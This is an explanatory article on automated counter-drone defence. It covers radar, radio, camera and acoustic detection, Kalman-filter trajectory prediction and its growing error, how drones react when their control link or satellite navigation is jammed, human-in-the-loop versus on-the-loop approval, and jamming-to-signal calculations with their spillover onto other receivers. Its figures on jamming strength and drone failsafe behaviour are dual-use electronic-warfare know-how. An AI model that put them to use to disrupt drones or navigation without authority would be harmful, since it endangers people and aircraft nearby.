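# Automated counter-drone defence: trajectory prediction, radio jamming and human oversight

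## How a radio-jamming defence against drones works

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and countermeasures to detect, track, identify and stop unwanted drones. Armed forces use these systems to protect bases, ships and convoys, while police and security services use them at prisons, sensitive facilities and large public events. Some countermeasures capture or destroy the drone with nets, projectiles or lasers. Radio jamming instead disrupts the signals the drone needs by transmitting interference so strong that a receiver can no longer use them.

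The market for these systems grew quickly. In 2015 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States found a dozen dedicated products. Four years later Holland Michel (2019), in *Counter-Drone Systems*, a survey for Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, counted 537, of which 259 used some form of jamming. Wang, Liu and Song (2020), in *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)*, divided a system into detection and "mitigation", meaning stopping the drone, and judged the work on both immature. A person or a program also has to judge what the sensors report, and newer accounts treat this as a separate phase. *On the construction of effective DRONEWALLS* (2026), a review of more than 400 studies, puts analysis and decision-making between detection and action. It also criticises researchers for often studying the phases in isolation. This is a weakness because in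 use each phase works on the output of the one before it, including any errors.

### From first detection to predicted path

Suppose a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, is flying towards an open-air concert at 15 metres per second, which Holland Michel gives as a fairly standard speed for a commercial model. The security team has a jammer and several sensors. The radar first detects the drone 1,200 metres away, so it will arrive in 80 seconds.

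Radar transmits radio pulses and measures the echoes, which give the direction, height and distance of whatever returned them. It works at night and in nearly all weather, even if the drone transmits nothing. *Review of Recent Trends in Sensing Methodologies and AI Techniques* (Rawat, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which covers 184 studies, gives its range as more than a kilometre. However, buildings and hills block radar, and small drones return weak echoes much like those of birds. Turning propellers add a faint pattern to the echo, but the radar has to observe the object for longer to detect that pattern. *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems* (Dominicus, about 2021), which presents the findings of a NATO research group, describes one way to handle this, in which operators run the radar at high sensitivity so that it misses few drones, accept the extra false alarms (harmless objects treated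 as threats), and have another sensor investigate each contact.

A radio receiver scans for the signals that pass between a drone and its pilot and compares them with a library of known ones. A match can identify the exact model, sometimes before take-off, and suitable antennas can also locate the pilot, which may make jamming unnecessary. Holland Michel reports that a federal team at the 2019 Super Bowl found it could usually just find the pilot and ask them to stop flying. But the receiver cannot detect a drone that has no radio link, and in cities Wi-Fi and Bluetooth crowd the same part of the spectrum. According to Rawat and colleagues, recognition software trained on clean recordings loses over 20 per cent of its performance when live Wi-Fi is present. The libraries also go out of date as manufacturers release new models.

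Cameras are mainly for confirming what the radar has detected. Once the radar gives a direction, an operator or image-recognition software can point a camera there, zoom in, tell a drone from a gull and perhaps make out what it carries. Ordinary cameras are of little use in fog or darkness, though thermal ones do better at night. A single camera also gives an accurate direction but very little information about distance.

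Microphones can detect drones by their rotor noise. They are cheap and work without daylight, a line of sight or a radio link. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026), which proposes a detector of this kind, also lists ease of deployment as an advantage. Their main weakness is short range. Rawat and colleagues report that microphones may register a drone at 300 to 500 metres in favourable conditions, but that reliable recognition of its type fades beyond 150 to 200 metres. At that distance the quadcopter is 10 to 13 seconds from the crowd. Wind and traffic noise shorten the range further, and a concert is probably one of the worst places to use them.

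Early systems relied on one kind of sensor and, according to *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025), gave many false alarms; current ones merge data from several. Brigadier General Matt Ross, director of the US government's counter-drone task force, similarly wrote in its handbook that no single technology resolves the drone threat, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. Merging sensor data takes time, though, because a radar may report ten times a second and a camera sixty, and the software must first line up their readings in time and space. Rawat and colleagues warn that half a second of delay can be enough to miss a fast drone with a physical interceptor. Even the slow quadcopter covers 7.5 metres in that time.

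The software combines these readings into a track, a running estimate of the drone's position and velocity that each new reading corrects. It also performs type recognition, which means deciding what kind or model of aircraft the track belongs to. Dominicus separates telling a quadcopter from a fixed-wing aircraft (one with wings, like an aeroplane) from the harder task of naming the exact model. The software can then use the track and type to make a trajectory prediction, an estimate, with its uncertainty, of where the drone will be some seconds ahead. The number of seconds is the prediction horizon. The simplest predictions just extend the drone's present motion.

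The prediction shows the concert team whether the drone is on course for the crowd or likely to pass to one side, and when it will come within range of the jammer. Holland Michel puts the effective range of many jammers at a few hundred metres. If the team's jammer reaches 300 metres and the sensors identify the object at 750 metres, the team has 30 seconds to decide before jamming can begin. The drone would then take another 20 seconds to reach the crowd.

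### The two signals a jammer can attack

The control link is the radio connection between the drone and its pilot. It carries commands up to the aircraft and usually video and flight data down. The autopilot gets its location from satellite navigation, which uses signals from GPS and similar satellites. A jammer can interfere with the control link, satellite navigation or both. Its success depends on the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the strength of the interference relative to the wanted signal at the receiver.

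Jamming the control link cuts off the pilot, but the autopilot can still determine the aircraft's position. The aircraft can keep flying and carry out its lost-link behaviour, the response its maker or owner has programmed for this case. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) lists hovering, returning home and landing. According to *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, an aircraft under manual control keeps flying on the pilot's last stick position until a timer runs out. By default, it then holds for a set interval in case the connection comes back; a quadcopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles. It returns, lands or, at the harshest settings, stops its motors only after that interval. Some owners may have chosen no reaction at all. The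 concert team therefore cannot expect the quadcopter to stop as soon as the jammer starts, and each second on the last command may bring it 15 metres nearer.

When a jammer blocks satellite navigation instead, the pilot can still steer, but the autopilot no longer has a reliable position. Sharifi and colleagues note that most small drones have no other way to find their position when following a route or returning home. Motion sensors can keep the aircraft level, but the wind can still push it sideways. *SafeSpect* (2025), a project on displays for pilots who inspect buildings by drone, simulated this drift as one of the hazards that came up in workshops with pilots. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, cites an experiment with similar results, in which the drones drifted, became hard to control and could not return home.

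Holland Michel and Dominicus describe milder effects, with drones hovering, landing or returning when they lose the satellite signal. The difference is probably due to equipment. A drone with a downward-facing camera can hold its place by measuring how the ground moves across the image. Dominicus also mentions return by inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up motion-sensor readings since the last known position, and so becomes less accurate as the flight goes on.

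Many products jam both signals at once, which can stop a drone from returning home because it needs a position to do so. An aircraft running PX4 that has lost both its pilot and its position fix attempts to return, lands if it cannot, and simply descends if it has no usable position estimate at all. A team that jams both signals to send a quadcopter away may instead bring it down where it is, or wherever the wind carries it.

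Some drones crash when jammed. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) describes laboratory tests on the Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter with no safe mode. When the experimenters disrupted its link, it crashed during programmed flight, but under manual control it held the last command and stayed in the air. One laboratory model is poor evidence about commercial drones, most of which do have a programmed response, but the tests show that the outcome can depend heavily on the flight mode.

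Some jammed drones keep flying and can stray off course. In March 2026 Ukrainian drones bound for Russian ports on the Baltic came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within about 48 hours, and one struck the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts consider Russian jamming of satellite navigation, or spoofing (the transmission of false signals), a likely cause. This is not proven, and small navigation errors also grow without interference on flights of up to 1,000 kilometres. Latvia's defence ministry was more definite about another stray drone, which NATO jets shot down. It said the drone had entered the country as a result of Russian electromagnetic warfare, according to Gulf News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*.

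### Why the type of aircraft matters

If the software mistakes a small fixed-wing aircraft for a quadcopter, its prediction will be off, because a quadcopter can stop, reverse or climb straight up, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving forward and needs room to turn. Rawat and colleagues describe speed, climb rate and turning radius as consequences of an aircraft's design, so the track offers a clue to the aircraft's type.

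The team may also jam the wrong signal. A hobby quadcopter generally has a pilot and depends on its control link, while a fixed-wing aircraft on a long programmed route may need few commands from a pilot and depend on satellite navigation instead. The team will also expect the jammed aircraft to hover, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do. If it runs PX4, has lost its control link and can no longer determine its position, it circles at a constant bank for a time and then descends, which requires much more empty ground underneath.

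These are only tendencies, since owners can change the settings. Models from the same manufacturer are harder to tell apart because their radio signals are similar, as Rawat and colleagues point out. Confusing two of them is probably a less serious mistake, since they are likely to fly alike and share default settings.

### Who approves, and when

By now the team has the drone's position, probable type and predicted path, but its purpose is much harder to establish. According to Dominicus, a decision-maker ought to know, among other things, the intention behind the flight, the likely target, what will happen if nobody intervenes and the risk of intervening. Holland Michel reports that at the same 2019 Super Bowl, an FBI team was "seconds away" from stopping a drone that turned out to belong to an authorised film crew. Broadcast identification, by which a drone transmits its identity and position,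 can help to filter out legitimate flights, but it cannot reveal the pilot's intentions.

Engineers and military writers distinguish two forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Volkov, Oriehov and colleagues (2026), who work at a Ukrainian air force university, use the terms in much this sense in *Evolution of Methods for Countering Drone-Based Airborne Threats*. In their account, people either validate the machine's responses as they arise, or supervise and step in when something needs correcting.

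An operator in the loop has 30 seconds, while the quadcopter closes from 750 to 300 metres, to check the track, the camera picture and the predicted path, and then approve or refuse jamming. If the operator is busy with something else, the system does not jam the drone, which reaches the crowd. With an operator on the loop, the jammer starts by itself when the drone comes within range, unless the operator cancels. The closest thing to an approval came earlier, perhaps before the concert opened, when somebody switched on the automatic mode and set its conditions. If the operator is busy, the system jams the drone no matter who owns it.

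Defenders want automation because they are short of time and people. In Holland Michel's example, a system that identifies drones at 750 metres leaves less than 50 seconds for the whole response. Dominicus describes systems in which a radar operator passes each contact to a camera operator, those two or a higher command decide how to respond, and another person operates the countermeasure. Organisers can staff such a system for a summit of a few days, but an air base cannot staff it all year.

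Several drones at once are harder to handle, because each needs its own track and its own decision within the same half-minute. Volkov and colleagues set a design target of under five seconds for the response cycle, but no measured performance supports it. A cycle that short would leave a person little time to do more than agree. Dominicus accepts that a fully automatic decision may be allowable in some cases, because the target is an inanimate object and the countermeasure may be harmless to people. Where the countermeasure endangers living creatures or disrupts civilian life, he wants rules of engagement, a requirement he links to "meaningful human control".

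### After the jammer starts

Jamming can cause harm in two ways, even though it involves no explosion. A drone that loses its signals may come down on people with its rotors turning and a battery that can catch fire, and any explosives it carries remain dangerous after it lands. The jamming also interferes with other receivers. Dominicus warns that satellite-navigation jamming affects every receiver in the vicinity, and Holland Michel raises the possibility that jamming could disturb air traffic management at an airport or interfere with emergency radio. Harm or disruption to anyone other than the intended target is called a collateral effect. More transmitting power extends the jammer's range but also increases interference with other receivers. Directional antennas and jammers that block only the drone's own frequency reduce this interference, though in 2019 Holland Michel found that these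 were only beginning to reach the market and were not yet certified as entirely safe.

Rawat and colleagues warn that a powerful jammer may also saturate its own system's radio receivers, and they call for protocols that coordinate the two. Without such protocols, the defenders may have to rely on radar and cameras to check whether the jamming worked.

It can be hard to tell whether the jamming has worked. If the quadcopter stops and hovers at 280 metres, it probably has, but the autopilot may only be holding until the link comes back, and a team that switches off too soon hands control back to the pilot. If the drone keeps coming, its lost-link timer may not have run out, it may be following a programmed route, or the interference may be too weak. These cases look alike on the track for the first few seconds, when the drone is less than 20 seconds away and the jamming is still affecting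 everyone else's receivers. Once the drone is on the ground, a bomb-disposal team may have to examine it before anyone collects it as evidence.

It is hard to say how often the whole sequence succeeds in practice. None of the manufacturers Holland Michel approached would give details of how their products had performed in real use.

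## Calculating where a drone will fly

Every prediction starts from the drone's track, which is built from slightly inaccurate readings. Suppose the concert team's radar measures the quadcopter's distance ten times a second, with a typical error of 5 metres. If the quadcopter were flying at 15 metres per second, software that calculated its speed from only the last two readings would typically be wrong by about 70 metres per second. The software therefore has to combine many readings, taken while the drone keeps moving. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which is named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán and dates from around 1960.

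### The Kalman filter

The filter keeps an estimate of the drone's state and a measure of how wrong that estimate may be. For a drone flying along a line, the state x can be two numbers, position p and velocity v. In *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) track drones that report nothing about themselves, using six numbers: position, velocity and acceleration along two horizontal axes. The measure of error is the covariance matrix P, a table that holds the variance of each number (the square of its typical error, or standard deviation) and records how the errors vary together.

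A motion model links one moment to the next. The simplest one, over a short time step Δt, is

p′ = p + vΔt,  v′ = v

or, in matrix form, x′ = Ax. The filter then alternates between two steps. The prediction step moves the estimate forward and recalculates the uncertainty:

x′ = Ax,  P′ = APAᵀ + Q

Q, the process noise, is an allowance for whatever the model leaves out, chiefly gusts of wind and the pilot's commands. When a reading z arrives, the correction step pulls the estimate towards it:

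K = P′Hᵀ(HP′Hᵀ + R)⁻¹,  x = x′ + K(z − Hx′),  P = P′ − KHP′

Here R is the variance of the sensor's error, and H picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures. The innovation, z − Hx′, is the difference between the sensor's reading and the predicted reading. The gain K determines how much the innovation corrects the prediction.

When the filter estimates a single number, the gain is P′/(P′ + R). Suppose the software predicts that the drone is 750 metres away, with a typical error of 4 metres, and the radar reads 760 metres, with a typical error of 8 metres. The gain is 4²/(4² + 8²), or 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from the prediction to the reading, to 752 metres. Its typical error is 3.6 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the reading. The filter also corrects the velocity, even if the radar measured only distance, because the covariance matrix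 links the two errors. A drone that has flown further than predicted was probably flying faster than estimated.

To forecast, the software runs the prediction step without correction. Hari Prasanth, Habibiroudkenar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Event-Only Drone Trajectory Forecasting with RPM-Modulated Kalman Filtering*, setting the time step to the prediction horizon.

In the basic filter, P depends on A, Q, H and R but not on the readings, so the stated uncertainty does not grow when a drone behaves strangely. Engineers therefore check whether the innovations are larger than expected from P′ and R. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that scales each squared innovation by its predicted variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The check is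 designed to catch falsified sensor data, but a wrong motion model can also trigger it.

### Choosing a motion model

According to Yan, Yang and colleagues, most existing trackers for such drones use the constant-velocity model above. Hari Prasanth and colleagues point out that for drones this model usually holds only for short intervals, and they forecast no further than 0.8 seconds. Tracking therefore depends heavily on Q, the process noise. A small Q gives a smooth track that lags behind when the drone turns, while a large Q follows the turn quickly but also follows the sensor noise. Hari Prasanth and colleagues vary Q using an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel and so picks up the rotation of the propellers. The filter multiplies the process noise on velocity by up to four when the propellers are spinning fast and speeding up, because a drone at high thrust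 is more likely to be manoeuvring.

Another approach, used by Yan, Yang and colleagues, is to run several models side by side, each with its own Kalman filter. They use a constant-velocity model, a constant-acceleration model and a set of constant-turn models with different turn rates. After every reading, the software scores each model by how probable the reading was under that model's prediction. If the drone banks left, the innovations of the left-turn model shrink and those of the constant-velocity model grow, so the software shifts probability to the left-turn model. A table of switching probabilities sets how readily this happens. *ARC-SORT* (2026), a tracker for objects in video, gives an object a 98 per cent chance of keeping its present kind of motion from one frame to the next, so the filter adapts over about 50 frames.

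The combined estimate is the average of the models' estimates, weighted by each model's probability, and its variance includes the disagreement between them. The average can be misleading. If a straight-on model and a left-turn model are equally probable and put the drone 100 metres apart, each with a typical error of 10 metres, the average is midway between them, where neither model puts the drone. The combined standard deviation of about 51 metres is at least large enough to show that the models disagree. Yan, Yang and colleagues accept this standard approximation, which gives them a single ellipse to work with.

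They also make the switching probabilities depend on how close the drone is to a no-fly zone. This may speed up the response to a real approach, but they later use the same distance again in their risk score, so closeness counts twice. The track of a harmless drone flying along the boundary is therefore no longer neutral evidence about that drone.

### How the error grows

Without corrections the uncertainty grows, and a simplified calculation shows how fast. Suppose that at the last reading the estimate has some error in position and some error in velocity, and that the drone also has a constant acceleration that the team does not know. After T seconds the velocity error has added T times its size to the position error, and the acceleration has added ½T² times its own. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

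variance = σₚ² + σᵥ²T² + ¼σₐ²T⁴

The symbols σₚ, σᵥ and σₐ stand for the typical sizes of the position error, the velocity error and the unknown acceleration. In this example they are 5 metres, 1 metre per second and 0.5 metres per second squared. That acceleration is only about a twentieth of gravity.

| Seconds ahead | Variance from position (m²) | Variance from velocity (m²) | Variance from manoeuvre (m²) | Typical error (m) |
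|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 39 | 9 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 625 | 27 |
| 20 | 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 102 |
| 30 | 25 | 900 | 50,625 | 227 |

The error in the predicted position is about 9 metres after 5 seconds and about 102 metres after 20. At 20 seconds, 96 per cent of the variance comes from the drone's manoeuvres, so a radar twice as accurate in both position and velocity would cut the error by less than 2 metres. Better sensors therefore help mainly with short-term predictions, since the accuracy of longer ones depends almost entirely on what the pilot does next. The concert team needs a longer prediction because it has 30 seconds between identifying the drone and being able to jam it.

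The formula is rough because it treats errors in position and velocity as independent, although a filter estimates both from the same readings. The assumption of constant acceleration matters much more, because 0.5 metres per second squared kept up for 20 seconds changes the drone's speed by 10 metres per second. If the acceleration instead took a new random value at each radar reading, ten times a second, the changes in speed would largely cancel out. The manoeuvre term would then grow with T³, and the error after 20 seconds would be about 22 metres. Yan, Yang and colleagues make this second assumption, adding process noise independently at each step. Neither assumption describes a pilot who holds a turn for a few seconds and then does something else, and the real error will often lie between the two estimates.

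### What the aircraft can do

The formula also gives impossible answers over long horizons. In the example, it gives a 95 per cent chance that after 20 seconds the drone will be inside a circle with a radius of 250 metres, centred 300 metres ahead. If the drone's top speed is 15 metres per second, more than half of that circle is out of its reach.

The reachable set is every point an aircraft could reach in a given time. *Dependent Reachable Sets for the Constant Bearing Pursuit Strategy* (2025) proves that, for an object that moves at constant speed and can turn instantly, this set is a circle whose radius is speed multiplied by time. At 15 metres per second, the radius is 300 metres after 20 seconds. Real aircraft need time to change course, and the time varies by type.

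*Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target with Multiple Agents* (Papaioannou, Kolios and Ellinas, 2022) simulates a team of drones that pursue and jam another drone. The set-up is based on field tests with a DJI M200-series quadcopter. The target has a mass of 3.25 kilograms, a top speed of 15 metres per second and a maximum force of 10 newtons, which limits its acceleration to about 3 metres per second squared. If air resistance is ignored, it can stop from top speed in about 5 seconds and 37 metres. A drone flying at top speed could therefore, five seconds later, be hovering 37 metres ahead, still flying 75 metres ahead, or up to 38 metres to either side.

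For a fixed-wing drone, *Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (2025) covers the corresponding case of a vehicle with a constant speed and a limit on how tightly it can turn. At 15 metres per second and a bank of at most 30 degrees, the turning radius is about 40 metres. If the aircraft weaves and is back on its original line after 5 seconds, it will be at least about 70 metres along that line. If it instead holds its tightest turn to one side for the full 5 seconds, it will be 38 metres ahead and 52 metres across.

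After 20 seconds, the difference between the two drones' possible positions has mostly disappeared. The quadcopter could be anywhere from 300 metres ahead of its present position to about 150 metres behind it. The fixed-wing drone could have turned round in 8 seconds and be about 175 metres behind. Knowing a drone's type therefore greatly narrows where it could physically be for the first several seconds, but helps rather little after that.

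Typical routes are probably more useful for predicting further ahead. Perrusquía, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning*, sort flights into mapping, point-to-point transit, package delivery and closed loops around a perimeter. They train a separate neural network on each kind to predict the box of airspace the drone will occupy, for example over the next 30 seconds, and weight the boxes by the probability of each kind of flight. The type of aircraft affects these probabilities, since a long straight transit suits a fixed-wing drone and a slow inspection suits a multirotor. But it does not determine the kind of flight, because either can fly a mapping route.

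Some errors about drone type are more harmful than others. If the software mistakes a fixed-wing drone for a quadcopter, it allows for stops the drone cannot make, so the prediction is too vague and the team may wait longer than it needs to. The opposite mistake makes the prediction too precise, because the quadcopter can brake and hover 37 metres ahead when the software has ruled out everything on that line closer than 70 metres. Type also affects the choice of σₐ. If the right value for a nimble racing drone is 2 metres per second squared and the software uses 0.5, the typical error after 5 seconds is 26 metres, but the display shows 9. The filter may then reject new readings as too far from the prediction to belong to this aircraft, and start a second track while the operator is still deciding about the first.

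The evidence for a drone's type is often partial. *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security* (2026), which proposes using mobile-network base stations as radars, lists the number of rotors, their speed and the aircraft's approximate size among the things an echo can reveal. Until such cues agree, it is safer to keep several possible types, each with a probability, as a switching filter does with its motion models.

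### Learned predictors

An engineer writes a filter's equations and can inspect its few settings, whereas a learned predictor gets its rule of motion from recorded or simulated flights. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network until its output matches what the drones did next. The input is usually a window of past positions at regular intervals, sometimes with speed, heading or camera images.

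A recurrent network reads this window one step at a time and keeps a running summary. The network in *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) takes 18 numbers per step, including the distance to the protected site, the time spent hovering and the number of orbits flown, and predicts positions 30, 60 and 120 seconds ahead. On simulated flights, its 30-second predictions were off by about 90 metres. A transformer compares all the steps in the window at once, so it can relate the current turn to a similar one much earlier. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible path. Running it many times produces many paths, some going left and some right, and their spread is an estimate of the uncertainty.

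That spread has a practical advantage. Bayizere trains the path predictor on squared error, and predicting the average of the possible paths minimises that error. If a drone may go left or right around a building, the predicted path then goes through the building. The averaged estimate of a switching filter has the same problem.

Work labelled "trajectory prediction" sometimes only estimates a drone's current position. *Efficient UAV Trajectory prediction* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has "diffusion framework" in its English title, but its network fuses laser and radar data to locate the drone frame by frame and does not predict future positions. *Label-Free Long-Horizon 3D UAV Trajectory Prediction via Motion-Aligned RGB and Event Cues*, a paper from 2025, states that most existing methods estimate where a drone is now, which leaves defenders little time to act.

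Learned predictors can pick up flight patterns that simple equations miss. But Hari Prasanth and colleagues warn that these predictors need a lot of data and transfer poorly to drone types and flight patterns outside the training set. In their short-horizon test, plain extrapolation beat the learned models. Poor transfer is a problem for defence because the drone that matters most may be one that nobody has recorded. Some researchers combine learned and equation-based prediction. *IMMNet* (2026), for example, joins a learned component to a filter that switches between constant-velocity, constant-acceleration and turning models.

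### Why the uncertainty matters more than the line

A team that has to weigh the danger to the crowd against the harm that jamming does to other people needs to know the probability that the drone will fly over the concert ground. Suppose the ground is 100 metres wide and the predicted path passes 40 metres outside its edge. If the drone is 5 seconds from drawing level with the ground, with a typical sideways error of 9 metres, that probability is negligible. If it is 20 seconds away, with an error of 102 metres, the probability is about 26 per cent. Even a predicted path through the middle of the ground would give only about 38 per cent at 20 seconds. Drawn on a screen as single lines, the two paths would look like a miss and a direct overflight, although their probabilities are fairly close.

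Yan, Kashima and colleagues calculate the probability that a drone is in the no-fly zone or a safety margin around it by adding up the bell-shaped distribution of its position over that area. Because an attacker may be falsifying the sensor readings, they repeat the calculation for every falsification that is physically possible and consistent with the data, and report the highest probability. If no physically possible falsification is consistent with the data, the monitor returns a probability of 1 as a precaution.

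Some risk scores look like probabilities but are not. Yan, Yang and colleagues enlarge the no-fly zone by the uncertainty of the prediction, then give a score between 0 and 1 according to how much of a chosen safety distance is left. A score of 0.9 means that a tenth of that distance is left, but an operator could easily read it as a 90 per cent chance of intrusion. That score triggers the highest warning, and the response may include starting countermeasures automatically.

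Papaioannou and colleagues calculate a growing covariance for the target's future path, but their planner positions the jamming drones using only the expected path. Ignoring this uncertainty probably does little harm in their simulation, because the drones replan every second and look only a few seconds ahead. The same approach would be a poor choice for a fixed jammer that has to commit half a minute in advance.

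The stated probability must also be calibrated, meaning that drones given a 25 per cent chance of entering the zone do so about a quarter of the time. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026), another hybrid of filter and neural network, tests calibration on a simulated radar target. The target turns in response to commands the filter does not receive, and the filter's noise settings are deliberately too low. Real trackers are likely to face similar conditions.

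### A path is not an intention

Even with a perfect prediction that the drone will be over the crowd in 50 seconds, the concert team would not know why it was going there. Perrusquía and colleagues call intention "a hidden attribute that cannot be observed directly", and use four kinds of flight as stand-ins for it. But a drone delivering a parcel can fly the same route as one delivering a grenade. The researchers' software also flags flights unlike any in its training data as potentially malicious, though an unusual flight may be harmless.

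The inference also fails in the other direction, because one purpose can produce many paths. In *AeroIntent*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated 990 flights across five missions: transit, reconnaissance, probing a boundary, strike and escape. They wrote between two and six flight programs for each mission and tested their software on programs that were new to it. It identified the right mission 71.56 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

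It is less clear what the software learns from such data. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, trained their own classifiers on the same flights. One that used the appearance of the images scored 0.66, and one that used only the drone's movement across them scored 0.41. They conclude that the accuracy is consistent with memorised flight programs and fixed features of the picture, and they found no sign that it depends on how fast the drone is closing in. Their evidence is correlational and they did not examine Chen and colleagues' own model, but it gives reason to doubt that software with a good score on this test has inferred a drone's purpose from its motion.

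In *DroneShield-AI*, Bayizere defines attack approaches by a flight pattern, so a classifier that recognises the pattern has not necessarily identified an attack. The features that distinguish this pattern, a steady heading and a final descent, appear only in the last 5 to 8 seconds of the 30-second window. By then, a decision about jamming may be overdue.

A pilot can also change their mind. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) notes that an uncooperative agent may switch goals without any observable signal. Other pilots may try to deceive. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) presents a method that labels aircraft hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, but states that the method does not model deceptive behaviour.

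*Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security* proposes comparing the path with a map of sensitive sites, which could distinguish a drone circling a power station from one circling a field. But a drone flying towards a stadium may be going somewhere else, or its pilot may want to film a concert. Camera images of what is hanging under the drone, or the pilot's explanation to police, are better evidence of purpose than the flight path.

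## Calculating when jamming is worth its risks

A security team may have to decide whether to jam a drone when it knows roughly where the drone is heading but not why. The team can calculate whether the interference would be strong enough, how far it would spread and how many seconds remain. It then has to weigh these results against what is at stake, which requires numbers that are much harder to get.

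### The jamming-to-signal ratio

In empty space a radio signal spreads out as it travels, so its power falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, a quarter of the power arrives. This applies equally to the pilot's commands and to the jammer's interference, and the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone's receiver is

J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₚ) × (dₚ / dⱼ)²

Here Pⱼ and Pₚ are the powers that the jammer and the pilot's controller radiate towards the drone, and dⱼ and dₚ are their distances from it. If the two powers are equal and the drone is 3 kilometres from the pilot and 1 kilometre from the jammer, the ratio is 3²/1², or 9.

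The formula assumes that nothing blocks or reflects either signal, that the drone's antenna receives equally well from both directions, and that all the jammer's power falls within the receiver's band. *Electromagnetic Attack*, a United States Air Force Academy course text, explains what happens when the last assumption fails. A jammer that covers ten times the receiver's bandwidth puts only about a tenth of its power into that band. In the example, this reduces the ratio from 9 to 0.9. The interference also covers ten times as much spectrum, which other people may be using.

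Close to the ground, reflections partly cancel the direct signal, so over longer distances the received power falls with the fourth power of distance. The ratio in the example would then be 81. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the electronic warfare trade journal JED, uses this steeper law for radios with low antennas. The free-space formula suits a drone better, because the higher the antenna, the farther away the steeper law takes over.

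JED's worked example also shows that a jammer's effect depends on the distance between the linked radios. When a jammer is 4 kilometres from a radio and the radio's partner is 3 kilometres away, the jamming signal reaching the radio is about twice as powerful as the partner's. If the partner comes within about 2.5 kilometres, its signal is stronger and the link recovers, but the jammer's operators may still believe they have cut it.

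For a drone, the ratio changes throughout the flight. If a pilot 4 kilometres from the jammer flies the drone straight towards it, and the pilot's transmitter and the jammer have equal power, the ratio is 1 when the drone is 2 kilometres from the jammer, 9 at 1 kilometre and 49 at 500 metres. Waiting therefore makes jamming stronger, but the team can calculate this only if it knows where the pilot is. If the pilot were 500 metres from the drone and the jammer 1 kilometre from it, the ratio would be only 0.25.

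The drone sends its video the other way, to a receiver beside the pilot. When the drone is 1 kilometre from the jammer, that receiver is 4 kilometres from the jammer, and the ratio there is 3²/4², or about 0.6. The pilot may therefore still receive live video when the jammer blocks the commands.

The ratio needed to jam a link depends on the receiver. JED treats 1 as the rough dividing line, but some receivers can pick out a signal much weaker than the interference. A calculated ratio of 9 is likely to be enough against a simple link but may not be against a more robust one.

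### How far the interference reaches

The jamming also reaches radios beyond the drone. A radio directly behind the drone, 3 kilometres from the jammer, receives a ninth of the interference power that the drone receives. The effect depends on the strength of the signal the radio is trying to receive. If that signal comes from a transmitter 500 metres away that is as powerful as the pilot's controller, the ratio of interference to signal is about 0.03 and nobody is likely to notice. If the same transmitter is 9 kilometres away, the ratio is 9, the same as at the drone.

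Satellite navigation is much easier to disturb. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the association of air navigation providers, attributes this to the extremely low power of the signals. They reach an aircraft at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, according to interference-testing guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2023), which coordinates air traffic across Europe. A small controller that radiates a tenth of a watt delivers roughly 10,000 times as much power to a drone 3 kilometres away. Because power falls with the square of distance, a jammer that radiated equally in both bands could match the satellite signal from about 100 times as far away as it could match the controller's.

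EUROCONTROL calculates that a transmitter radiating a tenth of a milliwatt 10 kilometres away reaches the limit of what an aviation receiver can withstand while searching for satellites. A receiver that has already locked on can withstand about four times as much. Pleninger, Hospodka and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft resilience to GNSS jamming and impact on ADS-B quality indicators*, jammed the receivers of several aircraft types, including Airbus and Boeing models, and separately estimated the power that breaks the lock and the power that prevents a new one. If the fourfold difference holds, an aircraft that loses the signal while the jammer is running may have to double its distance from the jammer to get the signal back.

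In practice, the curve of the earth usually limits a jammer's range. EUROCONTROL puts the radio horizon of a low-lying jammer, in kilometres, at about 4.12 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres, which gives about 71 kilometres for an aircraft at 300 metres and 412 kilometres for one at 10,000 metres. Hills and buildings block the signal for people on the ground, so a jammer that has no effect in the next suburb may still reach aircraft far away.

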